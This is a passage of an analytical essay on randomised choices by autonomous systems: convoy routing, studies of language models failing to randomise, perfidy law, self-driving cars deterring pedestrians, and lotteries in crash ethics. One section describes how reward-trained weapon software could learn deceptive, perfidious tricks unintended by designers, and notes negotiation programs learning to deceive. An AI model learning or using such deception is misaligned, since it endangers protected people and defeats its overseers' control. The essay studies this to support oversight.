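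Under Kerckhoffs's principle, cryptographers similarly design a cipher to remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The convoy's draw corresponds to the key and the one-in-three rule to the published cipher, so an explanation of the rule can circulate quite widely without putting the convoy at risk.

The draw needs protection. Computers usually calculate random-looking numbers from a starting number called a seed, and an enemy who stole the seed and knew the method could work out every future draw. The army can also keep the seed and reproduce the draws later to check that nobody tampered with them.

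Randomness works best when several actions are acceptable, as with the two roads. It is less suited to recognising targets, where only one answer is right, but it can still make a classifier harder to fool. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied attackers who make tiny changes to a picture so that a program misclassifies it. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the attacker, any fixed classifier has a weaker worst-case guarantee than some random mixture of classifiers. In tests on small photographs altered this way, their mixture classified 55% correctly, compared with 42% for a standard defence that trains one classifier on altered pictures.

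This is a real gain, but the mixture still misclassified 45% of the pictures. Pinot and colleagues also acknowledge that stronger attacks had overcome several earlier defences that combined classifiers by voting, so success against known attacks is weak evidence that a defence will withstand future ones. A weapon built like this might also attack a tractor on one pass and spare it on the next. For target recognition, an army would probably still have to rely on secrecy and on finding weaknesses before its enemies do.

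### Whether AI systems can randomise

A simple computer program can carry out the convoy's rule by generating a random number between 0 and 1 and choosing A if the number is below 1/3. The task is harder for language models, the systems behind chatbots, which matters if commanders ask these models for plans.

*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) found that language models do not randomise easily, even though they produce text by repeatedly drawing the next word or part of a word from a set of probabilities. Yang and Zhang asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When that probability was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time. On practical problems that called for a mixed strategy, they often worked out the right probabilities but failed to follow them.

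West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, traced part of the problem to training. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers usually then align it, which means training it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. West and Potts compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four aligned versions. Each version played rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to the model's probabilities for its next move, but not to the move actually drawn from them. The program played the counter to the most likely move.

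Against this opponent, a player who chose randomly among the three moves, with equal probability, would break even on average, for the same reason that the convoy can publish its rule. The larger base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%. The version aligned by Meta, Llama's developer, won 17% and lost 67%. In a game of hide-and-seek, a player who hid at random would have escaped about 86% of the time. The base model escaped 76% of the time and Meta's aligned version 31%. All four aligned versions started from the same base model and did worse than it in both games, so the further training is the likely cause.

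*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six newer models, each with and without a tool that returned a random number. In one task, the model had to choose one of two letters with a stated probability. In another, it played matching pennies, a game where one player wins more if their choices match and the other wins more if they differ. Foster used half of each model's choices to find an opponent's best reply, then measured how much that reply earned against the other half. The table shows how often the models took an action they were supposed to take one time in three, and how much more the opponent earned than it would have against perfect play.

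| Model | One-in-three action, no tool | One-in-three action, with tool | Opponent's extra earnings, no tool | Opponent's extra earnings, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 40.0% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.3% | 36.7% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 37.5% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 31.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 | 0% | 37.3% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 3.8% | 31.9% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

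Without the tool, a model told to send the convoy along A one time in three would almost always send it along B. If an enemy noticed, the convoy would lose about 5 on each trip, as it would if the model had not been told to randomise. With the tool, all six models chose A close enough to one time in three that chance could explain the difference.

The tool helped less in matching pennies, because using it was optional. In one version, Foster made one player's prize for matching on a particular choice eight times the basic prize. That player should still choose each option half the time, since the opponent could exploit any other mixture. Without the tool, all six models chose the option with the big prize at least 95% of the time. With it, Haiku's share fell to 55%, but Gemma 4's stayed at 99%, because Gemma 4 used the tool to get a random number in only 21 of 1,440 such decisions. In a sample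 of Gemma 4's answers without the tool, Foster found that it had calculated the right mixture every time, then given reasons for a single choice. In the original version of this experiment, 96% of human players also chose the option with the big prize.

Showing the models their earlier choices did not solve the problem. When told to take an action one time in three, Gemma 4 took it exactly three times in 44 of 48 runs of ten decisions. Independent draws would have produced exactly three in about 12 runs. An enemy who had counted three trips along A could be fairly sure that the rest of the ten trips would be along B.

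The problem also affects whole fleets. Without the tool, two copies of the same model playing for the biggest prize made the same choice at least 90% of the time. If every convoy used the same model, an enemy who had studied one could ambush the others.

The commercial models Foster tested were not their makers' most capable, and stronger ones may randomise better. But an army does not need a language model that randomises well. People or a planning program can set the probabilities and an ordinary random number generator can make the draw, as long as the language model cannot override the result.

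### Ruses and perfidy

Unlike deception, a random choice hides something from the enemy without giving them false information. Article 37 of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty usually called Additional Protocol I, sets the boundary between lawful and unlawful deception.

The article permits ruses of war, which mislead the enemy or lead it to act recklessly without breaking any rule of international law. CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a legal summary from NATO's cyber defence centre, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. For example, the convoy's commander may send empty trucks along A or let the enemy find a false timetable.

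A fighter commits perfidy by leading an enemy to believe that the law protects the enemy or requires the enemy to protect the fighter, intending to betray that belief. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. The Ukrainian Red Cross' *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* gives the example of a soldier who pretends to be wounded and then kills someone who comes to help. Pretending to surrender or to be a civilian in order to kill is also perfidy. If such tricks became common, soldiers would stop sparing people who really were wounded or surrendering.

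The scope of the ban on perfidy is disputed. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* reports that a Red Cross study of customary law found that the ban, including on capture by perfidy, applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. CCDCOE quotes an American military manual that says using perfidy to capture people may be lawful. *Law-of-War Perfidy* argues that governments have narrowed the ban so far that it no longer protects a minimum of good faith between enemies.

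The question can also arise without autonomous weapons. *Did the U.S. Plane Resembling a Civilian Plane Used in Boat Strike* (Zagaris, 2026) discusses a New York Times report that the US military used an aircraft painted to look civilian to attack a boat in September 2025, killing eleven people. Whether this was perfidy depends partly on whether there was an armed conflict and whether the people on the boat were meant to rely on the aircraft's civilian appearance.

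### A weapon that learns to deceive

An army might train a weapon's software in simulated battles and reward it for surviving and destroying targets. After millions of attempts, the software may find moves that work because they mislead the enemy, even though nobody designed them and the software does not understand what the enemy believes. Programs trained to negotiate with each other have learned to deceive in this way.

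Some of these moves would be lawful. Lawyers generally accept that a military aircraft may transmit a false military identification signal. But an armed drone that transmits an airliner's signal to get close enough to kill soldiers is acting perfidiously. The reward for survival and destruction does not depend on whether the deception is lawful. The airliner's signal may even bring a higher reward, because an enemy who obeys the law will not fire at an airliner. Such training could therefore make a weapon most perfidious towards the enemies who most respect the law.

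A harder case is a damaged robot tank that plays dead and opens fire when soldiers approach to inspect it. Some analysts consider this perfidy, but would allow the tank to ambush a robot sent to salvage it, because the ban on perfidy protects only people. It is doubtful that ambushing the soldiers is perfidy. The law does not protect a wrecked machine from attack, so the soldiers may believe only that the tank is harmless, rather than legally protected, and armies have long treated feigned inactivity as a lawful ruse. It would be different if the tank's army had announced a surrender and the soldiers approached because they thought the fighting was over.

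The tank may therefore make exactly the same movements in a lawful ruse and in an act of perfidy. The legal difference depends on the false belief that makes the trick work. A record linking the tank's sensor readings to its decision to stop would make the behaviour traceable, but would not identify that belief. The army's lawyers need an explanation that also covers the enemy's response.

Developers could look for tricks that exploit respect for surrender by simulating an enemy who ignores surrenders. If a trick stops working against that enemy, it probably depended on such respect. The army could also prevent the weapon from using known signs of protection, such as white flags and civilian signals. This is simpler and does not require anyone to understand the network, but it would miss tricks that use ordinary actions the army cannot forbid, such as stopping a tank.

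An explanation also matters for responsibility. Perfidy requires an intention to betray the enemy's confidence, and software presumably has no such intention. If no person knew about the trick, one could argue that nobody committed perfidy even though soldiers died because of it, which would leave a responsibility gap. A commander who understands how the trick works and uses the weapon anyway does have that intention. Armies might then prefer not to find out how the trick works, so the duty to investigate what a weapon has learned has to apply before anyone deploys it.

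### Deceiving a machine

People will also try to deceive autonomous weapons. Perfidy depends on belief, confidence and trust. *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (Velenczei, 2025) observes that lawyers have generally taken these to require a conscious mind. If a machine cannot have them, soldiers might lawfully pretend to surrender to a robot and then destroy it.

The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* favours a test based on what the machine does. If a system holds its fire because it has classified something as protected, it has in effect relied on the signal, whether or not it believes anything. This is a reasonable way to interpret "confidence", but a difficulty remains because destroying an uncrewed robot does not kill, injure or capture a person.

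A stronger reason for extending the ban is that it would help protect people who really do surrender. If enemies can safely fake surrender to a weapon designed to spare those who surrender, its designers have a reason to remove that feature, and soldiers who surrender in good faith may then die. The law already covers part of the problem, since Article 38 of the Protocol forbids misusing the red cross or the flag of truce, whether to deceive a person or a machine.

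Even a deception that involves no protected sign can endanger civilians. During the Vietnam War, communist soldiers played recordings of vehicle noise beside American sensors in the jungle, and bombers attacked forces that were not there. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) considers what follows if false signals lead an enemy to attack a place where civilians are present. This would not normally be perfidy, because the deceiver has not feigned protected status, but the deceiver may have been able to foresee the deaths. The article describes the law on countering enemy weapons by such means as ill-defined. An army should therefore find out where enemy fire is likely to land before it uses a weapon that has learned to draw that fire away from itself.

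## Self-driving cars and pedestrians who know the car will stop

If a self-driving car stops for everyone, pedestrians can walk out in front of it whenever they like. The temptation to do so is a milder version of an enemy's temptation to fake surrender to a weapon that spares soldiers who surrender. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, the urban planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball argues that pedestrians stepping out at will could bring traffic in dense city centres close to a standstill.

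### Crossing with impunity

On most streets today, pedestrians wait for cars even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car is neither, and it obeys traffic law. Millard-Ball infers that pedestrians who know this can cross with impunity, provided the car can detect them and has room to brake. He compares riding in such a car to driving down a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children", according to UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*.

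Carmakers have a strong motive to build such cautious cars because they may have to pay for any collision. Maclean's reported that Volvo and Google had said they would accept liability for crashes involving their self-driving vehicles.

Pedestrians also have to know which cars drive themselves. The Drive notes that while people drive some cars and computers drive others, a pedestrian who cannot tell which are which has reason to wait for all of them. This gives companies a motive to make their self-driving cars look ordinary. The Scottish Law Commission reports that one response to a British consultation on self-driving cars relayed developers' claims that other road users might behave differently around cars labelled as self-driving and stop them from working properly.

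Engineers call a robot's failure to make progress among people the freezing robot problem. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* describes the original form, in which the robot's software finds that every path through a crowd might lead to a collision, so the robot stays where it is. Better prediction can solve this, because people normally make room for one another and software that expects them to cooperate will find a way through. It would not help a car in Millard-Ball's city, where the car would correctly predict that pedestrians will step out because they know it will stop.

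### A game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Millard-Ball compares a crosswalk to this game. Suppose a pedestrian and a car are about to reach the same spot, and each must either yield or go without knowing what the other will do. Whichever yields loses 1 for the short delay, whatever the other does. Whichever goes loses nothing if the other yields, but if both go, they collide and each loses 1,000. The table gives the pedestrian's loss first.

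| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian yields | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Pedestrian goes | 0 and 1 | 1,000 and 1,000 |

The game has two pure equilibria, in which neither side chooses at random. In one, the car goes and the pedestrian yields, as on most streets today. In the other, the pedestrian goes and the car yields, which is Millard-Ball's outcome. Neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, since whoever yields would swap a delay for a collision.

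There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random, as the convoy's commander did. If the car goes with probability q, going costs the pedestrian 1,000q on average and yielding costs 1. The pedestrian is willing to choose at random only if these are equal:

1,000q = 1, which gives q = 1/1,000

The same calculation applies to the car, so each goes one time in 1,000, and both go in one encounter in a million. A taxi company that gave 500,000 rides a week, with ten such encounters per ride, would have five million encounters and about five collisions every week.

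The company would gain nothing from these collisions. In the mixed equilibrium, the car's average loss is 1 per encounter, the same as if it always yielded, while the pedestrian's rises from 0 to 1. Both sides yield and wait for each other in 998,001 of every million encounters, so the mixed equilibrium does little to prevent freezing.

A threat works better if the car can observe the pedestrian and respond. If people know that a car will fail to yield slightly more often than one time in 1,000, their best choice is to wait, and the car can drive on safely once it detects that they are waiting. Collisions then happen only when someone steps out anyway. But the car must sometimes carry out the threat, or people will stop believing it. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models an encounter in which the pedestrian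 moves first and the car responds. With the costs above, a car that finds someone in the road can brake at a cost of 1 or continue at a cost of 1,000, so it brakes. The pedestrian can foresee this and steps out, so a car that always makes the best choice at the last moment cannot make a credible threat.

The number of collisions depends heavily on how much worse a collision is than a delay. If it is a million times as bad, each side goes one time in a million, and the same fleet would have a collision about once in 3,800 years.

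### Sequential Chicken

Real pedestrians and drivers can change speed several times as they approach each other. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) proposes a model of this called Sequential Chicken. It divides both paths into squares and time into turns. On each turn, the car and the pedestrian simultaneously choose to move one square or two. Moving only one square loses time, but both are much worse off if they reach the crossing point together.

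Each turn is a small game of chicken whose payoffs are the values of the positions it leads to. If the car is y squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian is x squares from it, the next position is one of these four:

(y − 1, x − 1), (y − 1, x − 2), (y − 2, x − 1), (y − 2, x − 2)

A computer starts with the final positions, whose costs it knows, and works backwards to find the best probabilities at every distance.

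When the two sides are equally close and have the same amount to lose, each should rarely yield at first, then yield with a probability that rises each turn towards one half. The contest ends as soon as one side slows down and the other does not, and the faster side passes first. Over successive turns, the chance that a given side has yielded at least once approaches certainty but never reaches it. For example, a side that yields with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% on five successive turns has an 85% chance of yielding at some point. The small remaining chance of a collision makes the threat credible.

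The model needs an estimate of how much people care about avoiding a collision compared with saving time. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) reviews several attempts to measure this. Pairs of people who walked across each other's paths in a laboratory behaved as if a collision were only about as bad as losing three seconds, but people who met a simulated car in virtual reality behaved as if almost no time saving could justify a collision. Camara and Fox think the walkers treated the laboratory task as a competition because they knew nobody would get hurt.

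### An experiment with a real vehicle

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, April 2026) reported the first test of the model with a physical self-driving vehicle. Each of 27 volunteers crossed the path of a small one-seat vehicle 20 times. Its top speed was 0.2 metres per second, about a seventh of normal walking pace. Soni and Fox also slowed the volunteers down by telling them to put one foot in every floor tile.

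Whenever the vehicle and the pedestrian were on course to collide, the software chose the vehicle's next speed, full or half, at random, using the probabilities from Sequential Chicken. It counted a collision as equal to losing 100 seconds. The participants knew that a passenger could stop the vehicle by releasing a switch.

Pedestrians hardly ever yielded when they were 4 metres from the crossing point, but nearly all had yielded by the time they reached it. The increase between those points closely followed the model's curve, which fitted best when the model treated a collision as equivalent to a three-second delay. Pedestrians won 57% of the contests, but this is weak evidence about real streets because the experimenter kept moving the vehicle's starting point to make the contests close.

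People would plainly give up more than three seconds to avoid being run over. The vehicle was slow, and the passenger could stop it. The model also counts a near miss as a collision, so Soni and Fox suggest that people were partly avoiding the discomfort of having the vehicle so close. A street car should not use this figure, because if a delay counts as a loss of one second and a collision as a loss of three, each side in the one-shot game goes one time in three, and they collide in one encounter in nine.

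The model also failed at very short range, predicting that people within a metre of the crossing point would yield about half the time, when almost all of them yielded. More fundamentally, Soni and Fox did not repeat the crossings with a vehicle that always yields, so they cannot show that the threat made people wait.

The passenger had to make an emergency stop in only three of 540 crossings. The pedestrians said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without the emergency stop as a safeguard. They took advantage of a stop they trusted, as Millard-Ball predicts people will.

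### A deliberate chance of hitting someone

Any car may fail to stop for a pedestrian because of a fault, and engineers try to remove such faults. A car that carried out the threat in Sequential Chicken would hit someone because its software was working as intended. This is worse than not being fail-proof, because the designers would have chosen the failure. Camara and Fox call it undesirable and unethical, and warn that the law might treat a death as premeditated, and so as murder rather than manslaughter. The programmers could answer that they wanted pedestrians to wait and didn't want to hit anyone, but a company whose cars had five collisions a week could hardly claim that it hadn't expected them.

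Defenders of the threat can argue that people already wait at the kerb because a few human drivers are drunk or distracted, and that a programmed risk of one in a million might be smaller than the risk they pose. But nobody keeps drunk drivers on the road to make pedestrians wait, and a city that removes them has no reason to reintroduce the danger. A threat also deters only people who understand it. Small children and confused people would still step out, and they would suffer a disproportionate share of the collisions.

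A self-driving car may also misidentify why people are in its way. In 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should ever drive towards pedestrians if it might touch or injure those who did not move. They noted that a careful human driver with the right of way may edge forward through people who are crossing, but should not if they are gathered around a casualty in the road. A person can usually tell these situations apart at once, but software may not be able to.

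In the model, whoever has less to lose also has an advantage. Camara and Fox observe that buying a heavy SUV can therefore be rational for drivers in a hurry, because others will yield to them more often, and that other people may then buy heavier cars too. They suggest taxing such cars to discourage this. A self-driving fleet that used the model against pedestrians would exploit the same imbalance.

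Programming a threat may also be unnecessary. If being hit is a million times as bad as waiting, a pedestrian should wait whenever the chance that the car will fail to stop is greater than one in a million. No company can prove that its cars fail to stop less often than that, so their ordinary faults may be enough to make a careful person wait. Millard-Ball's argument therefore depends more on how safe people believe the cars are than on how safe they actually are.

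### Penalties short of a collision

Camara and Fox would replace the rare collision with something milder and more frequent. In the one-shot game, a pedestrian has reason to wait if

chance of the penalty × size of the penalty > cost of waiting

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as waiting, a chance of just over one in 1,000 is enough to deter pedestrians from stepping in front of a car. A fright that is only twice as bad as waiting has to happen more than half the time to deter them.

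Their preferred penalty is to bring the car uncomfortably close. Suppose a car moving at 5 metres per second (11 mph) takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It needs about 4.3 metres to stop. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second takes about 1.4 seconds to cross in front of a car 2 metres wide, and the car covers about 7.1 metres in that time. If the car is more than 7.1 metres away, the pedestrian can finish crossing before it arrives, and if it is less than 4.3 metres away, it cannot stop in time. Between those distances, the pedestrian has to trust the car to brake. Camara and Fox found that a similar calculation for a vehicle moving at walking pace closely matched the distances at which people start to feel crowded by others.

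A car could enter this range and then stop, causing discomfort but no injury. But on a slippery road where the car can brake only half as hard, it needs about 6.1 metres to stop, so it would hit the pedestrian if it came within 5 metres before braking.

People may also get used to it. In a 2021 editorial, Paul Hansen discussed a developer's idea that cars could lurch "safely" at pedestrians who step out. Hansen thought this would work a few times, until people learned that the threat was idle. Camara and Fox could reply that a car rushing towards someone is unpleasant even if it always stops. Researchers could measure whether it is still unpleasant after the hundredth time, but 20 crossings each at 0.2 metres per second are not enough to tell.

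Other proposals include sounding a horn, spraying water at people who block the car, and showing their pictures on a screen. Camara and Fox cite reports that Chinese authorities have tried water sprays and public displays against jaywalkers, and that Shenzhen has tested using face recognition to fine them. They consider the legal status of even small penalties unclear. When a company's car imposes a penalty, there is also no judge, and the penalty is the same for someone who blocks the car for fun as for someone who crosses slowly because of a bad hip.

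### Signals, fines and street design

Fox and colleagues found that some risk of collision is unavoidable in their model when position is the only signal the two sides can give. Other signals, such as a traffic light, can remove that risk. Suppose a light gives the car and the pedestrian priority equally often. Each then waits half the time, for an average loss of 1/2, and they never collide. Both do better than in the mixed equilibrium, where each has an average loss of 1. Neither has a reason to disobey the light if the other is going to obey it.

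Signals on the car itself could help in the same way by showing whether it is about to yield. In 2023 a Waymo product manager told Tech Brew that features in development would let people near the car "know what it's thinking about". But signals work only if people are willing to take turns, and if a car always stops for someone in the road, a pedestrian can ignore both its display and the traffic light.

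Fines could deter such people without putting them in danger. Someone who would pay 10 pence to avoid a short wait has reason to wait if the chance of a £50 fine is above one in 500. The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart point out that obstructing free passage along a highway is already a crime. That offence would presumably cover somebody who stands in front of a car to annoy its passengers, but not somebody who just crosses the road. Fining people often for ordinary crossing would also require a lot of surveillance, which the cars' own cameras could provide.

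Cities can also change their streets, and Millard-Ball describes two opposite policies. A city could keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks, fencing the pavements and punishing jaywalkers, or it could give busy streets to pedestrians and have cars drop passengers at the edge of the district. In a further scenario that TransportXtra reports, some travellers go back to driving themselves because self-driving cars are too slow.

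Hansen quotes Millard-Ball, who does not regard slow cars as a disaster, as liking self-driving cars to the extent that they push cities towards walking and cycling. In the one-shot game, the outcome he describes has no collisions and the lowest possible combined losses, since only the car is delayed. The case for restraining pedestrians is stronger where hundreds of people cross one after another and hold up a full bus, but a traffic light or footbridge can solve that problem without threatening pedestrians.

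### Evidence from robotaxis

The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart found many examples of pedestrians in early trials stepping in front of automated vehicles, or making it hard for one to leave a car park by not giving way. But evidence that this has become a habit in cities with robotaxis is thin and mostly anecdotal. During five Waymo rides in San Francisco in June 2023, a Tech Brew reporter saw pedestrians and drivers keep well clear of the car, apparently because they were unsure what it would do. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), a reader describes the cars freezing or overreacting to minor obstacles. That resembles the original freezing robot problem, in which the software is too cautious even though nobody is exploiting it.

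Pedestrians also cannot rely on the cars to stop. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded Waymos driving past him more than a dozen times as he tried to use a marked crosswalk. One person's experience cannot show how common this is, but it is a reason for anyone crossing that street to wait.

Waymo has made its cars more assertive. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a product manager at the company, who said it had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Ludwick called this necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Waymo's cars will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, for example. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began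 accelerating as soon as he had passed the front of it. Police in nearby San Bruno stopped another after an illegal U-turn.

None of this amounts to a programmed chance of hitting someone. A car that moves off as soon as the pedestrian is clear saves a second or two without threatening anyone, although it leaves less room for error if the pedestrian turns back. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports an engineering professor's account of a Waymo that crept forward before a person had finished crossing. Creeping forward is closer to the small penalties Camara and Fox have in mind. But Waymo said its aim was to blend in with other traffic and be more predictable, whereas a mixed strategy would make each car's next move harder to predict.

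According to Bindley, Waymo was reporting in December 2025 that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers. That figure combines pedestrians with everyone else on the road and includes miles the cars drove before they became more assertive, so we cannot tell from it whether assertive driving has made them more dangerous to pedestrians.

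## Whether random choices can be controlled and explained

A car could also choose at random for ethical reasons, rather than to outwit pedestrians. Alexei Grinbaum (2017), a physicist and philosopher at a French research centre, argues in *Délivrer l’ordinateur du mal* that when a car cannot avoid harming someone, it should draw lots to decide whom it harms. Grinbaum considers this the only ethically acceptable strategy, even if one course would endanger more pedestrians than the other.

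He objects to the alternative of giving the machine a ranking of lives. Software compares options by number, so programmers would have to assign numbers to things that people refuse to rank. In an interview in Orange's *Randomness*, he adds that people who face such a choice decide partly by instinct and cannot fully say why, whereas nothing is hidden in a formula fixed in advance. He also thinks that a machine learns the words "good" and "evil" from its data without knowing good or evil, and that people will judge it as if it did. Since a draw is neither good nor bad, drawing lots would take the machine out of moral judgement, though he accepts that the harm would remain.

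Grinbaum's model is a story from the Book of Joshua. Israel has lost a battle because somebody took forbidden goods, and in the Talmud's version Joshua asks God for the culprit's name. God refuses to be an informer and tells him to cast lots. The lot falls on Achan, who protests that it could have fallen on Joshua. Joshua replies that lots will also divide the promised land among the tribes, and Achan confesses. On Grinbaum's reading, Achan understands that the people's trust in the procedure is at stake. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the lot identified a guilty man, while a lottery in a crash would only pick one innocent person instead of another.

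The computer scientist Serge Abiteboul thinks the proposal would need truly random numbers, for example from a quantum device, because an ordinary program only calculates numbers that look random. Grinbaum replies that apparent randomness is enough, as long as users think the choice was random. He gives the example of programs with "undefined behaviour", where nobody has specified what the program does in some case, so the result looks random even to the programmer.

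This standard is too low, because a result that nobody specified may still be the same every time. If the car swerved left in every unspecified case, people on the left would bear all the risk while everyone believed that chance was deciding. A lottery is fair because of the chances it gives people, whatever they believe about it. Numbers calculated from a seed can still provide those chances if nobody could predict or choose the seed, so Grinbaum is probably right that a car doesn't need a quantum device.

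### Someone has to install the lottery

Grinbaum later sat on the working group behind *Le « véhicule autonome »* (2021), an opinion from CNPEN, France's national committee on digital ethics. It lists random choice as one of several possible responses to such dilemmas and suggests that a draw would break the chain of causes leading to the harm. But CNPEN also notes that the method of selecting an action is necessarily fixed in advance. Somebody therefore decided that the car would draw lots, between which options and with what odds, so the draw is itself part of the chain of causes.

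The matter cannot be left open either. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) points out that a car's program must contain some rule for these cases, even if they never arise.

Grinbaum could accept all this, since he agrees that people define every ranking a machine uses. He wants to stop people from treating the machine as a moral agent, not to excuse its makers. But the lottery does little to serve that aim. According to CNPEN, a car is not a moral agent because its designers defined the algorithms that determine its actions, and this applies whether the car draws lots or always brakes in its lane.

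Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a person who consciously settles an important matter by tossing a coin. This person knows that the method is random, so they must accept that others will hold them accountable for the outcome and cannot blame the coin. A manager who tossed a coin over whether to repair a bus's faulty brakes would be to blame for the crash that followed. A doctor who tossed a coin between two patients with equal needs would also have to answer for the result, but could justify it because, unlike the manager, they had no good reason to choose one option over the other.

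Responsibility may also trace back to a decision made before the one to draw lots. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an example from philosophy in which a captain orders Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot and threatens to shoot them all if Jim refuses. Frances Kamm argues that responsibility traces back to the captain, who created the choice. People often create a car's dilemmas too. If a car comes round a blind bend too fast to stop, investigators should ask who let it drive at that speed before they ask how it chose its victim. Two of CNPEN's other options would prevent some dilemmas by keeping automated cars out of certain districts or giving them their own lanes.

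### Lotteries for life and death

Philosophers have defended lotteries most successfully where the possible harms are equal. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, considers a case in which one of two people must suffer a harm that would be equally bad for either. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The total is the same whether one particular person is certain to be harmed or a fair coin decides between them, yet the coin seems fairer. John Broome's explanation is that both people have an equally strong claim to be spared, and although only one can be, a lottery gives each of them a chance.

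An American court considered a version of this idea in 1842, when Alexander Holmes, a sailor, was tried for helping to throw passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat. The judge told the jury that people in equal positions should have drawn lots.

Random choice is harder to justify when the numbers are unequal. In 1977, John Taurek imagined a supply of medicine that could save either one person who needed all of it or five people who each needed a fifth. He would toss a coin to decide. He argued that nobody suffers five deaths, because each person loses only their own life. Taurek's argument is the best support available for Grinbaum's view that a car should draw lots even when the numbers differ, but many philosophers reject it. Some prefer a weighted lottery, which draws one of the six names at random and saves that person, along with anyone who can share the medicine.

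Suppose there are 60 crashes in which a car must kill either one person or five. The choice of rule makes a large difference:

| Rule | Chance that the one person is spared | Average deaths in 60 crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Always hit fewer people | 0 | 60 |
| Draw one of the six names | 1 in 6 | 100 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1 in 2 | 180 |

Taurek considered one person making one choice, but Thoma observes that a car's designers settle many cases at once. In her example, a car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in a car behind it. A human driver might reasonably stay in lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such encounters, cars that always stayed in lane would kill 300 people on average, cars that tossed a coin would kill 250, and cars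 that always changed lanes would kill 200. If people did not know which of the three positions they would be in, they would be safest with cars that always changed lanes.

This reasoning counts people without ranking them by age, wealth or anything else. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) agrees with Grinbaum that there is no obvious way to encode complex human morals in software. But he notes that a car can predict several crash paths and take the one with the least damage or the lowest chance of a collision. Designers can therefore program a car to endanger fewer people without deciding whose life matters more.

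Saving the larger number is also unfair, since a car's four passengers would always take priority over one person on the pavement. Tossing a coin is a poor remedy, because it gives that person an even chance of being hit by a car that would otherwise have missed them. Everyone in Taurek's example was already dying, so the argument for lotteries applies to crashes only when the people involved are already in similar danger.

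Even then, a car that always brakes in its lane has an advantage, because people who know what it will do can jump out of the way. A convoy randomises its route to avoid an ambush, but a car has no such reason to be unpredictable, because pedestrians are not trying to attack it.

### What tracing requires of a draw

Random draws do not rule out tracing, because tracing requires somebody to understand what a system may do, not to know what it will do on a particular day. Sparrow's gunner, for example, knows that some shells land off target and remains responsible for firing.

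At least one person has to know a randomising system's options, their probabilities and the likely effects of each, and must expect to answer for whichever option the system picks. In this respect, it is easier to take responsibility for a deliberate draw than for an opaque network. Taddeo and Blanchard worried about outcomes that nobody foresaw, but a commander can list every result of a draw between two roads before the convoy leaves.

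This suggests testing whether the person could defend each option on the list if they had ordered it outright. An officer who could not justify sending trucks down road A cannot excuse the order by saying that A had only a one-in-three chance of being chosen. Giving an indefensible option a tiny probability does not solve the problem, because a fleet that makes millions of draws a week will probably still select it sometimes.

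Tracing can still fail if people divide the work badly. A game theorist may calculate the odds without knowing that road A passes a hospital, while the commander who knows about the hospital assumes the program will avoid it. Neither would understand what the system might do.

### What tracking requires of a draw

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system working with probabilities can satisfy tracking, but they seem to mean programs whose detections are uncertain. Extending their claim to programs that deliberately randomise requires a further step in the argument.

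Tracking concerns what a system would do if the reasons or the facts were different. When a system chooses at random, the answer is a set of probabilities, so the reasons have to act on those:

- An option that the relevant reasons forbid must have a probability of zero.
- When the relevant facts change, the probabilities must change with them.
- If a decisive reason against the chosen option appears after the draw, the system must abandon that option while it still can.

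Suppose a school bus breaks down on road A, where an ambush would now endanger the children. The convoy must exclude A from its random draws, even though this makes its route predictable. If it has already drawn A, it must turn back.

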